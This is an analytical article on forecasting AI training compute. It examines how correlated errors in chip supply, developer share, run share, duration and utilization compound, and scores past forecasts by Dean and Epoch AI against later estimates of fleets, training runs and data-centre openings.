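Chip output and the leading developer's share of it are probably positively correlated, because strong demand for AI tends to raise both. Investment pays for new factories, and the companies that attract the most of it outgrow the rest. In 2025 the world's stock of AI chips tripled, while OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled, according to Epoch AI. A shortage could have the opposite effect, reducing output while the richest buyers take a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that as memory became scarce, Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. But Nvidia designs chips and doesn't compete with OpenAI for them, and scarcity was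 not the only reason its share rose. The effect of demand seems stronger than the effect of shortages.

A developer with a larger fleet may need a smaller share of it for any one run. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's run share fell as its fleet grew. This is only one case, but it could happen at other developers too, because the best size for a run depends on training methods and data as well as the number of chips.

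A company that plans a run as a fixed number of chip-hours can trade run share against duration, for example by using twice the chips for half the time. Transformer reported that a pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need 800,000 H100-class chips for months. On half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, that run would take about ten months, more than three times GPT-4's 90 to 100 days. If run share and duration have a correlation of −0.5, their combined error factor is 2.3, compared with 3.2 if they are independent.

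Chip shortages should also lengthen training runs, making the correlation between chip output and run duration negative, but Epoch AI's 2024 forecast used +0.5. In the three-year budget, a correlation of +0.5 between these factors raises the total from 6.1 to 7.2, and −0.5 lowers it to 5.0. Getting the sign of one correlation wrong can therefore change the total about as much as removing all uncertainty about chip supply.

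Larger clusters lower MFU slightly. At the rate Meta saw with Llama 3.1, a run with 2.5 times as many chips as expected would lose about 6% of its MFU, which is small compared with an error factor of 2. The correlation between chip count and MFU is therefore only about −0.1.

MFU and duration probably have a stronger negative correlation. A run with frequent failures takes longer and uses its chips less efficiently. So does a run with more reinforcement learning than planned, if the extra work is added to the pretraining.

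Unlike the trade-offs, ambition moves the factors in the same direction. A company convinced that much larger models will be worth the investment will rent more chips, put more of them into one run and train for longer. If several companies think so, chip output rises as well. If they lose confidence, all four factors could fall short of the forecast together, which is the best reason not to rely on the trade-offs to cancel errors.

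The table turns these arguments into two sets of correlations. The numbers are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Pair | Trade-offs dominate | Ambition dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Chip output and developer share | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Chip output and run share | 0 | +0.3 |
| Chip output and duration | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Developer share and run share | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Developer share and duration | 0 | +0.3 |
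| Run share and duration | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Run share and MFU | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| MFU and duration | −0.2 | −0.2 |

They lead to these combined error factors:

| Assumption | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs dominate | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| All factors independent | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Ambition dominates | 5.8 | 10 |
| Every pair at +0.3 | 9.1 | 16 |

In the last row, a correlation of only 0.3 more than doubles the error factor because it applies to all 15 pairs of the six factors. That row is too pessimistic, since several pairs are clearly negatively correlated. Assuming independence gives a result near the middle of the two more realistic cases, so it is a reasonable default even though the factors aren't truly independent. Rounding up a little for the chance that ambition dominates gives an error factor of about **4.5 for one year ahead and 7 for three years ahead**.

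The assumed correlation matters most for unlikely outcomes. In the one-year forecast, the chance of a run above 5e27 FLOP is 14% with independent errors, 7% if trade-offs dominate and 18% if ambition dominates. The median is 1.9e27 FLOP in all three cases.

### How published models treat correlation

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast models the correlations between inputs in the most detail. It assigns each input a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile and fits a distribution to them. It then uses a Gaussian copula to correlate the inputs without changing their individual distributions. The copula draws a set of correlated normal variables and converts each one into a value from the matching input's distribution.

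Besides the correlations for duration, Epoch AI set a correlation of +0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in US data-centre power, because companies that invest heavily in one will invest in the other. It also used +0.5 between total power and the size of the largest campus, and +0.3 between power and the bandwidth between data centres. The correlation between duration and power growth is also +0.5, although Epoch's reasoning again implies a negative one. Epoch lists no correlation between the leading developer's share and any other factor.

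In each simulated case of their R&D analysis, Denain and Wu applied one MFU and one price to all of a company's models, reasoning that both mostly reflect market conditions at the time. For a company with four models of equal cost, these two inputs then give the total an error factor of about 2.0. Drawing separate values for each model would have reduced it to about 1.4, because high and low values would partly cancel. Using shared values is more cautious, and it is probably right for price. MFU surely varies somewhat between models, so the truth for that input likely lies between fully shared and fully separate values.

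The Epoch AI estimates of developers' fleets use a correlation of 0.5 in two places. One is the correlation between Google DeepMind's share of Google Cloud's computing and its share of the rest of Google's computing. Both shares are guesses about how much Google favours DeepMind, so if one is too high, the other probably is too. The correlation raises the error factor for DeepMind's overall share of Google's fleet from about 1.36 to 1.45.

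The other correlation is between Anthropic's reported spending in 2024 and in 2025, and it makes the estimate of growth more precise. Each figure has an error factor of 1.2. If their errors were independent, the growth estimate would have an error factor of 1.3. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.2, because an accounting difference that inflates both years partly cancels when one is divided by the other. When two estimates are multiplied instead, a positive correlation increases the error.

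Elsewhere, Epoch mostly assumes independence. It samples Google's stocks of TPUs and Nvidia chips separately, which it acknowledges is a simplification. An error in Google's total spending would affect both in the same direction, but Google may also have bought fewer of one because it bought more of the other. In its chip sales model, Epoch assumes no correlation between the price of Nvidia's GB200 and the premium for the newer GB300, but this hardly matters because the premium is only 10–20%.

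### Growth errors compound

An error in a growth rate gets larger every year. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows 2× a year instead of the 2.5× a forecaster expected:

- after one year: 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25 times too high
- after four years: 2.5⁴ ÷ 2⁴ = 39 ÷ 16 = 2.4 times too high

Errors in forecast growth can also be correlated between years. If growth is equally likely to be above or below expectations each year, regardless of what happened the year before, the errors partly cancel. The logarithm of the total error then grows with the square root of time, so a typical error of a factor of 1.25 in each year becomes a factor of about 1.6 after four years. If growth is wrong by the same ratio every year, the error reaches a factor of 2.4.

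Persistent errors are more plausible for chips, because slow factory construction or weak demand can hold back output for years. The error factors for chip output reflect this, rising from 1.4 after one year to 2.5 after three and 4 after five. Independent yearly errors would give only 1.8 after three years and 2.1 after five.

Whether errors in yearly growth carry over from one year to the next makes a large difference in a forecast to 2030. Epoch AI's 80% range for growth in chip production was 30–100% a year. Over six years, steady growth of 30% multiplies production by 4.8 and steady growth of 100% multiplies it by 64, a 13-fold difference. Drawing a new growth rate from the same range every year would produce an 80% interval whose ends differ by a factor of only about 3. Anyone simulating yearly growth has to decide how much of each year's error carries over, because drawing each year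 separately will make the forecast look far more certain than it is.

With a lag of one quarter, faster growth also lowers the working share, from 84% at 2× a year to 80% at 2.5×. This negative correlation reduces the gap in working chips after four years from a factor of 2.4 to 2.3, which is too small a change to be worth modelling.

### Errors the formula misses

The formula gives each factor its own error, but one definition can change several factors at once. Counting the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models would, at the high estimate, raise OpenAI's share of the world's capacity by 25%. It would also lower GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's fleet from 30% to 24%, because the run used the same 63,000 chips either way. The two changes cancel if both shares use the same definition. If OpenAI's share comes from a source that counts Microsoft's chips and GPT-4.5's share comes from one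 that doesn't, the estimate of the run will be 25% too large.

Some uncertainties are also lopsided or have two peaks. For example, because OpenAI's gigawatts may include cooling, the range for its fleet extends a factor of 1.4 below the median but only 1.26 above it. Run share may have two peaks. If a developer will use either 30% of its fleet for a major new model or 7.5% for a smaller one, the geometric midpoint is 15%, which matches neither plan. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution whatever the shapes of the factors, but six factors may be too few if one of them is wide and has an odd shape. In Sandberg and colleagues' seven-factor model, the two peaks of one factor were still visible in the result.

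A ceiling on how many chips can work together cuts off the top of the distribution. In the one-year budget, the median number of chips set aside for the run is 960,000, with an error factor of about 3. The number that can work together has a median of 1.2 million and an error factor of 2. Taking the smaller of the two in each simulated case changes the forecast like this:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
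|---|---|---|---|
| Chips set aside | 330,000 | 960,000 | 2.8 million |
| After applying the ceiling | 320,000 | 810,000 | 1.6 million |

The ceiling lowers the median even though that median, 960,000, was below the ceiling's own median of 1.2 million, because the ceiling could turn out to be lower than expected. Comparing only the medians would miss this effect. Epoch AI's 2024 model also compared whole distributions. It took the minimum of the runs that power and bandwidth would allow, then the maximum of that result and what a single campus could support. The calculation in the table assumes that the size of the run before the limit is applied and the ceiling are independent. But developers who plan larger runs also build larger sites, so the real ceiling probably removes somewhat less of the upper tail.

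Biases are harder to deal with than random errors because more data doesn't remove them. For example, Epoch AI's count of TSMC's 3 nm wafers was higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025. Its annual total was about 8% higher, close to the average of the quarterly gaps, whereas random errors would have partly canceled over the year.

Epoch's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which was about 1.8 times too high, is a more serious case. Epoch had fairly good evidence about two data centres built for Anthropic, which together held about a million of the chips. To estimate the total, it had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips were at those two sites. Neither a more accurate count at the sites nor more simulations with the same assumption would have corrected that guess.

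## Predictions checked against disclosed clusters, fleets and runs

In April 2025, Dean predicted that the world would have 18 million H100e by the end of the year, and that a leading company would finish a training run of 4e27 FLOP by February 2026. The chip forecast was close, since chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The run forecast was probably about eight times too high, since the largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP.

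In most other checks, forecasters who started from chip supply similarly did well on chips and fleets but overestimated the largest run. However, many of the outcomes used in these checks are themselves estimates, and some come from the same calculations as the forecasts.

### Disclosed, observed and estimated outcomes

Companies have disclosed few numbers that forecasts can be checked against. OpenAI published its electrical capacity for three year-ends. SpaceX's 2026 prospectus gave the rent that Anthropic pays for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, but rent is a poor guide to the number of chips. According to Transformer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in July 2025 that the company would bring more than a million GPUs online by the end of the year. The mix of chips in Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet implies about 1.1 million GPUs at the end of 2025, so Altman was probably right.

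Satellite images and permits are good evidence of when a site opened and roughly how much power it can use, but the number of chips inside is less certain. According to Epoch AI, power estimates are more reliable when the type and number of chips are known than when analysts have to infer power from the cooling equipment.

Nearly everything else is an outside estimate, and the estimators often share data. Dean took the trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI and compared the starting fleets with Epoch's 2024 ranges. The predictions are now checked against Epoch's newer estimates, and Dean gave feedback on the Epoch article that contains the 20 million figure. The estimates may still be right, but they could agree because they share an error, such as the same miscount of TPUs.

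Dean's forecast looks more accurate for OpenAI when the fleet is measured in chips than in power. Dean expected the leading developer to have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.62 million, which is 7% below Epoch's estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed its fleet's power rather than a chip count, and reported 1.9 GW. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 GW worldwide, and 9% of that is 1.35 GW, which is 29% below OpenAI's figure.

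The two scores differ because Dean assumed about 830 watts per H100e, while Epoch's figures for OpenAI imply about 1,090. At Dean's wattage, 1.9 GW converts to 2.3 million H100e, which would put the fleet forecast well short. Epoch's wattage is more believable because it comes from the specifications of whole servers, so Dean's fleet forecast was probably good, though that conclusion depends on the conversion from watts to H100e as well as the disclosure.

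Estimates of run size are much less reliable. Epoch AI has published two values for Grok 3, 3.5e26 FLOP and, in its mid-2025 list of large models, 4.6e26. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak 16-bit throughput would need about 180 days to reach the higher value, but xAI released the model 168 days after its cluster came online. The lower value fits better unless xAI used more chips or achieved unusually high utilization.

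The estimates for GPT-4.5 are even further apart. The same list gives 6.4e25 FLOP, which Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. An estimate based on the probable cluster and dates is about 2.6e26, four times as high. Dean's estimate for OpenAI's main pretraining run of 2024 was 3e26. A forecast for that run could therefore look accurate or several times too high, depending on which estimate is treated as the actual value.

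### The scorecard

The August 2024 row in this table extends the midpoints of Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for two years. The April 2025 rows come from Dean, and the November 2025 row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast made | Quantity | Predicted | Later value | Ratio | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
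| Aug 2024 | World stock, start of 2026 | 12M H100e | 20M sold | 0.6 | Growth in chip output |
| Apr 2025 | World stock, end of 2025 | 18M H100e | 20M sold | 0.9 | Growth in chip output |
| Apr 2025 | World stock, end of 2026 | 40M H100e | About 50M sold | 0.8 | Growth in chip output |
| Apr 2025 | Power for AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 GW | 22–30 GW | 0.5–0.7 | Watts per chip |
| Apr 2025 | Google's chips, end of 2025 | 4.0M H100e | 5.0M | 0.8 | Spending or price per chip |
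| Apr 2025 | Meta's chips, end of 2025 | 2.7M H100e | 2.3M | 1.2 | Spending or price per chip |
| Apr 2025 | xAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.5M H100e | 0.6M in use | 2.4 | Announced spending |
| Apr 2025 | Leading developer's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.6M H100e | 1.74M | 0.9 | Small errors that cancel |
| Apr 2025 | Leading developer's computing costs, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16.3 billion | 0.8–1.0 | Small |
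| Apr 2025 | Largest run by May 2025 | 1e27 FLOP | 3.5–4.6e26 (Grok 3) | 2.2–2.9 | Chips and time for one run |
| Apr 2025 | Largest run by February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 5e26 (Grok 4) | 8 | Chips and time for one run |
| Nov 2025 | Colossus 2 during 2026 | 1.4M H100e | 1.48M | 0.9 | Small |

All three forecasts of the world's stock were too low. The value for the end of 2026 is provisional. It applies 2.5× growth to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists 2.6× growth for the most recent year.

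Dean's forecast of the 2025 total was close, but Dean misjudged wafer supply, considering it "very unlikely" to limit chip production over the following three years. The 3 nm shortage came in 2026, too late to affect the 2025 total, and growth in 2026 still seems to have exceeded the forecast.

Forecasts for single companies were less accurate than the world total. Dean's figure for xAI assumed that the company would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, as it had announced. xAI's two main data centres ended the year with far fewer chips than $30 billion should have bought. Some chips may have been awaiting installation, but probably not enough to explain the 2.4-fold gap. In the world total, overestimates for xAI and Meta partly cancel the underestimate for Google.

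Errors also offset each other in the forecast of the leading developer's fleet. Dean multiplied a stock of 18 million usable chips by a 9% share for the leading developer. About 16 million chips were actually in service, and OpenAI's share was 11%, so the forecast's stock was too high by a factor of 1.1 and its share was too low by a factor of 1.2.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, also found that growth in computing was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Across categories, AI progress was moving at 58–66% of the predicted pace. The average was 75% when each of the 15 predictions, seven of them about computing, was counted separately. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which independently follows the same predictions, finds that the compute scale-ups have mostly slipped. Both could be right if the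 tracker gives more weight to training runs than to chips.

### A 2026 run estimated from its cluster

Outside analysts have put the largest models of early 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at 1e27 to 1.3e27 FLOP. At least one of them later halved a first guess of 1e27. The top of the range comes from a simple calculation for 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak:

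200,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

A cluster of 300,000 Trainium2 chips gives about the same result. Either cluster would need roughly 300 MW.

The 300 MW is an assumption rather than an independent measurement. Analysts started from the 1 to 2 GW that each leading company had at the end of 2025 and assumed that 15–30% of it went to one pretraining run. Forecasters have to make the same kind of assumption to convert a fleet into a run, so the result can't test whether they chose the right run share.

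The utilization is also about twice what developers have achieved in published 8-bit tests. At 30% of the 16-bit peak, the same cluster gives

200,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.3 × 7.9e6 ≈ 4.7e26 FLOP

which is almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4. So 5e26 and 1.3e27 could describe the same chips working for the same three months. A reasonable range for the largest run completed by early 2026 is 5e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP, and the choice of utilization accounts for the whole width of it.

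The accuracy of another forecast also depends on that choice. In 2025, Josh You told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Such a run came at least several months earlier if the higher estimates for 2026 are correct, but it may not have happened yet if utilization was ordinary.

### Which step made the run forecasts too high

The bottom-up estimate is still useful for locating the error in Dean's forecast. The table compares its inputs with those for Agent-1, the model that was supposed to take 4e27 FLOP:

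| | Forecast for Agent-1 | Bottom-up estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fleet | 1.62M H100e | 1.74M H100e | 0.9 |
| Share of fleet in the run | 40% | 11.5% | 3.5 |
| Length of run | 8 months | 3 months | 2.7 |
| Utilization, of the 16-bit peak | 30% | 80% | 0.4 |
| Size of run | 4.1e27 FLOP | 1.3e27 FLOP | 3.2 |

The forecast fleet was slightly too small, so chip supply can't explain the overestimate. The forecast assumed that the training run would use too many chips for too long, which raised the result by a factor of more than nine. The bottom-up estimate uses a very high utilization, which raises it too and offsets much of that error in the comparison. With 30% utilization in both columns, the forecast would be 8.6 times the estimate.

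Grok 3 provides better evidence than the 11.5%, which analysts assumed, because the size of its cluster is public. Dean's figures for Agent-0, the model due in May 2025, amount to 240,000 H100e for eight months, or 1.9 million chip-months. Grok 3 used about 550,000 chip-months if it trained on 100,000 H100s for all 168 days between the cluster's launch and the model's release. Dean therefore gave Agent-0 at least 3.5 times as much chip time as the largest known run of the period probably took.

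The error comes from assuming that one model at a time gets the full 40% share that covers all of a company's training. A run using 20% of OpenAI's actual fleet for 4.2 months would total about 1.1e27 FLOP at 30% utilization, or 7e26 at the 18% typical of runs with a lot of reinforcement learning. Both totals fall within the range for early 2026. The chain can therefore give a sensible answer with a smaller run share and a shorter run, though this isn't a clean test because the 20% partly reflects what outsiders learned about GPT-4.5.

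Epoch AI's 2024 method gives an even larger number. It would allow one run at the start of 2026 to use 26% of 12 million chips, or 3.2 million, and perform about 2.9e28 FLOP, more than 20 times the highest estimate for a real run. Epoch's figure was an upper limit, so the gap only shows how far below it developers have stayed.

Over this period, a forecaster could have predicted the largest run more accurately by extrapolating from GPT-4 at a constant growth rate than by using the detailed chip forecast. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 4× a year from there gives 5e26 by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and 1.5e27 by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Both are close to the estimates. Growth of 5× a year, the rate that Epoch AI measures for leading language models since 2020, gives 9e26 and 3e27, which are about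 twice too high. Two comparisons are little evidence, however, and a forecaster who relied on the trend alone would not foresee a chip shortage.

### Could larger runs be secret?

The best argument against this scorecard is that someone may have trained a much larger model without disclosing its size. AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026 was that no run had used more compute than GPT-4.5, but it reported "extremely wide uncertainty" and said a larger run was hard to rule out. Epoch AI also says it has limited data on closed models released after early 2025. Some observers thought xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP by late 2025, although Transformer called the claim dubious and noted estimates closer to 1e26.

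On Dean's assumptions, OpenAI would have needed 648,000 H100e from July 2025 onwards to finish a run of 4e27 FLOP by February 2026. If its fleet grew smoothly, it averaged about 1.4 million H100e over those eight months, so the run would have used 46% of the company's computing capacity in that period.

No single site was large enough either. Epoch AI's dated list of data centres shows 490,000 H100e at the world's largest site in late February 2026. OpenAI's largest site, Fairwater in Atlanta, had no recorded capacity until October 2025. OpenAI would have had to connect several sites and keep almost half its fleet on one model for eight months while it served about a billion users. A secret run of 1e27 or even 2e27 is believable, but it would only reduce the overestimate from a factor of eight to a factor of two to four.

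Secrecy matters more for the second half of 2026 because developers now have much larger sites. OpenAI's Abilene campus had about 510,000 H100e in late May. A five-month training run on all of them at 30% of peak 16-bit throughput would use 2e27 FLOP. The outside estimates for 2026 also predate GPT-6, which researchers at Epoch had expected to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The largest run by December 2026 could therefore be well above 1.3e27 FLOP without anyone outside the company knowing.

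### Did the clusters open on time?

Forecasts for individual sites are easier to check because construction is visible from space. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's dated observations and the latest sizes in its data centre database:

| Site | Predicted date for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Latest size |
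|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Project Rainier) | January 2026 | February–March 2026 | 818,000 H100e |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April–August 2026 | 1,475,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Apparently not yet | 769,000 |
| Meta's Prometheus | May 2026 | Apparently not yet | 770,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | By early November 2026 | 1,019,000 |

The dated observations are in H100e, so the third column requires converting them to power. New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power for its 818,000 H100e. At the same ratio, the 690,000 H100e it had on 23 March needed about 875 MW, and cooling and other overheads would bring that to just over 1 GW. In early February it had only 470,000 H100e, so it must have passed 1 GW between those dates.

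Fairwater Atlanta now has 636 MW of IT power and Prometheus has 676 MW. Adding a generous 40% for cooling and losses brings them to 890 and 950 MW, both below 1 GW. Epoch had described Fairwater Atlanta as borderline, and Epoch's power estimates are too imprecise to rule out that either site has passed 1 GW. Abilene may have been on time or up to four months late. The other four seem to have been between one month and more than eight months late.

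xAI had planned to take Colossus 2 from the start of construction to 1 GW in 12 months. It took roughly 14 to 17. The site then kept growing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gave it 1.11 million H100e in August, and the latest figure is a third higher. The November 2025 forecast of 1.4 million for 2026 was therefore right about the size, even though the site reached its first gigawatt late.

On-site power plants provide a separate check on Colossus 2. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile with satellite images from May 2026, puts the site's generating capacity at about 1,300 MW. Dividing by 1.4 for overheads leaves about 930 MW for computing, close to the 946 MW that Epoch estimated in August. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two chip counts, because it comes from different equipment. The latest estimate of 1,246 MW of IT power would need more generation than Cleanview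 counted, but more was under construction, according to the profile.

Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026, and the site had about 450,000 H100e by mid-April. But the site's expected completion date has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, a delay that a forecaster would have missed by extending the schedule from the first phase.

Predictions over a few months have been more accurate. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected the size of Colossus 2 for July, New Carlisle for late June and Abilene for November, and all three seem to have reached their projected sizes on time or within weeks. Prometheus was projected to have a million H100e by October but has 770,000 in the latest data. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was projected to reach 990,000 H100e in mid-November but isn't yet among the five largest.

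Data centre projects are often delayed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 fell behind schedule. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that for 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate expected problems at 30–50% of 140 projects with a combined 16 GW. Those figures cover data centres of many sizes. Among the largest sites, four out of five appear to be delayed, which suggests that they are late more often, though the sample is tiny.

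Delays at individual sites don't necessarily make a forecast of total capacity wrong. If the world's capacity grows 2.5× a year, a three-month delay at every site would lower the total by a fifth. But some sites open on time, and stronger chip production has so far more than made up for the late ones. For a developer that plans to train at one particular site, a delay there could still delay the run.

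Extrapolating the size of the largest site has worked reasonably well. In the older trend for AI supercomputers, size doubled every nine months. Continuing that trend from the 200,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in February 2025 gives about 1.05 million by December 2026, 30% below the actual size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's newer trend, with a doubling every seven months, gives about 1.5 million, which is almost exactly right. Epoch fitted this trend to data up to May 2026, so much of the agreement is unsurprising and only the last six months are a real test.

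### Forecasts that can be scored next

| Date | Forecast | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 40M H100e in the world | Chipmakers' revenue, reported in early 2027 |
| March 2027 | A run of 2e28 FLOP | Disclosure by the developer, or the size of its clusters |
| May 2027 | A published model trained with at least 1e27 FLOP | Developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates |
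| November 2027 | A run on about 2.5M H100e | Satellite images and company statements |
| End of 2027 | 100M H100e in the world, with 20% at one developer | Revenue, and OpenAI's next capacity figures |
| End of 2027 | Fairwater Wisconsin able to do 225 GPT-4-size runs a month | Satellite images and permits |
| End of 2028 | Five more Stargate sites complete | Satellite images and permits |
| End of 2030 | A run of 2e29 FLOP | Disclosure, or cluster sizes and dates |

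Dean's forecast of 2e28 FLOP for Agent-2 in March 2027 is almost certainly too high. That much compute requires an average of 1.9 million H100e training one model for a year, starting in April 2026. At 4× annual growth, OpenAI's whole fleet would have been about 2.5 million H100e that month, and the largest site in the world had about 700,000.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a public forecasting question about the 1e27 threshold. It will be resolved by a statement from the developer or, failing that, an estimate from Epoch AI. Epoch's estimate would count regardless of its confidence rating, even if it were speculative. A forecaster is therefore partly predicting how Epoch will treat utilization. A three-month run on 200,000 H100s would pass the threshold at 40% of the 8-bit peak but reach only half of it at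 30% of the 16-bit peak.

The prediction of a run on 2.5 million H100e by November 2027 extrapolates past growth in training runs. Google DeepMind's Goodnight site should have about 2 million by October of that year, and Cedar Rapids 3.5 million by mid-November if it isn't late again. To meet the prediction, a developer would have to connect sites or start using a new one immediately. Even then, images could show only that one place had enough chips, not that they were all used for one model.

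In December 2025, Lee forecast that Fairwater Wisconsin would be able to do 225 GPT-4-size training runs a month in 2027. It will probably miss that target. At the time of the forecast, Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 a month with about 370,000 H100 equivalents, so 225 would take about 3.6 million. Epoch AI now expects the Wisconsin site to have 890,000 in February 2027 and to reach full size in 2028.

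OpenAI's next disclosure will be the best test of developer share. Dean expected the leading company to have about 20 million H100e at the end of 2027. If OpenAI has 12 GW by then, all of it running GB200s, it will have about 14.5 million H100e. Nvidia's Rubin chips do more computation per watt, so the real number could be closer to Dean's. Checking the forecast will again require converting gigawatts into chips, and a breakdown of the fleet by chip type would remove much of the uncertainty.

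Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists five sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan that are all due in the fourth quarter of 2028. Together they should provide about 8 GW. None had any capacity when Epoch published the list, so images of their roofs and cooling equipment in 2027 will show whether the dates are realistic.

Some forecasts may never be properly checked, because too few developers publish enough about their models for anyone to count the large ones with confidence. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its list from mid-2025 had only two, Grok 3 and a speculative entry for Claude Opus 4.

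Epoch AI's forecast of a 2e29 FLOP run by 2030 can be checked before then. If the largest run in mid-2026 was 1e27 FLOP, reaching 2e29 by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 3.2× a year. If it was 5e26, it requires 3.8×. At these rates, the largest run should reach about 4e27 to 6e27 FLOP by the end of 2027. If it is smaller, training compute would have to grow faster than 4× a year afterwards, when the leading companies may have little room left to increase their share of the world's chips.
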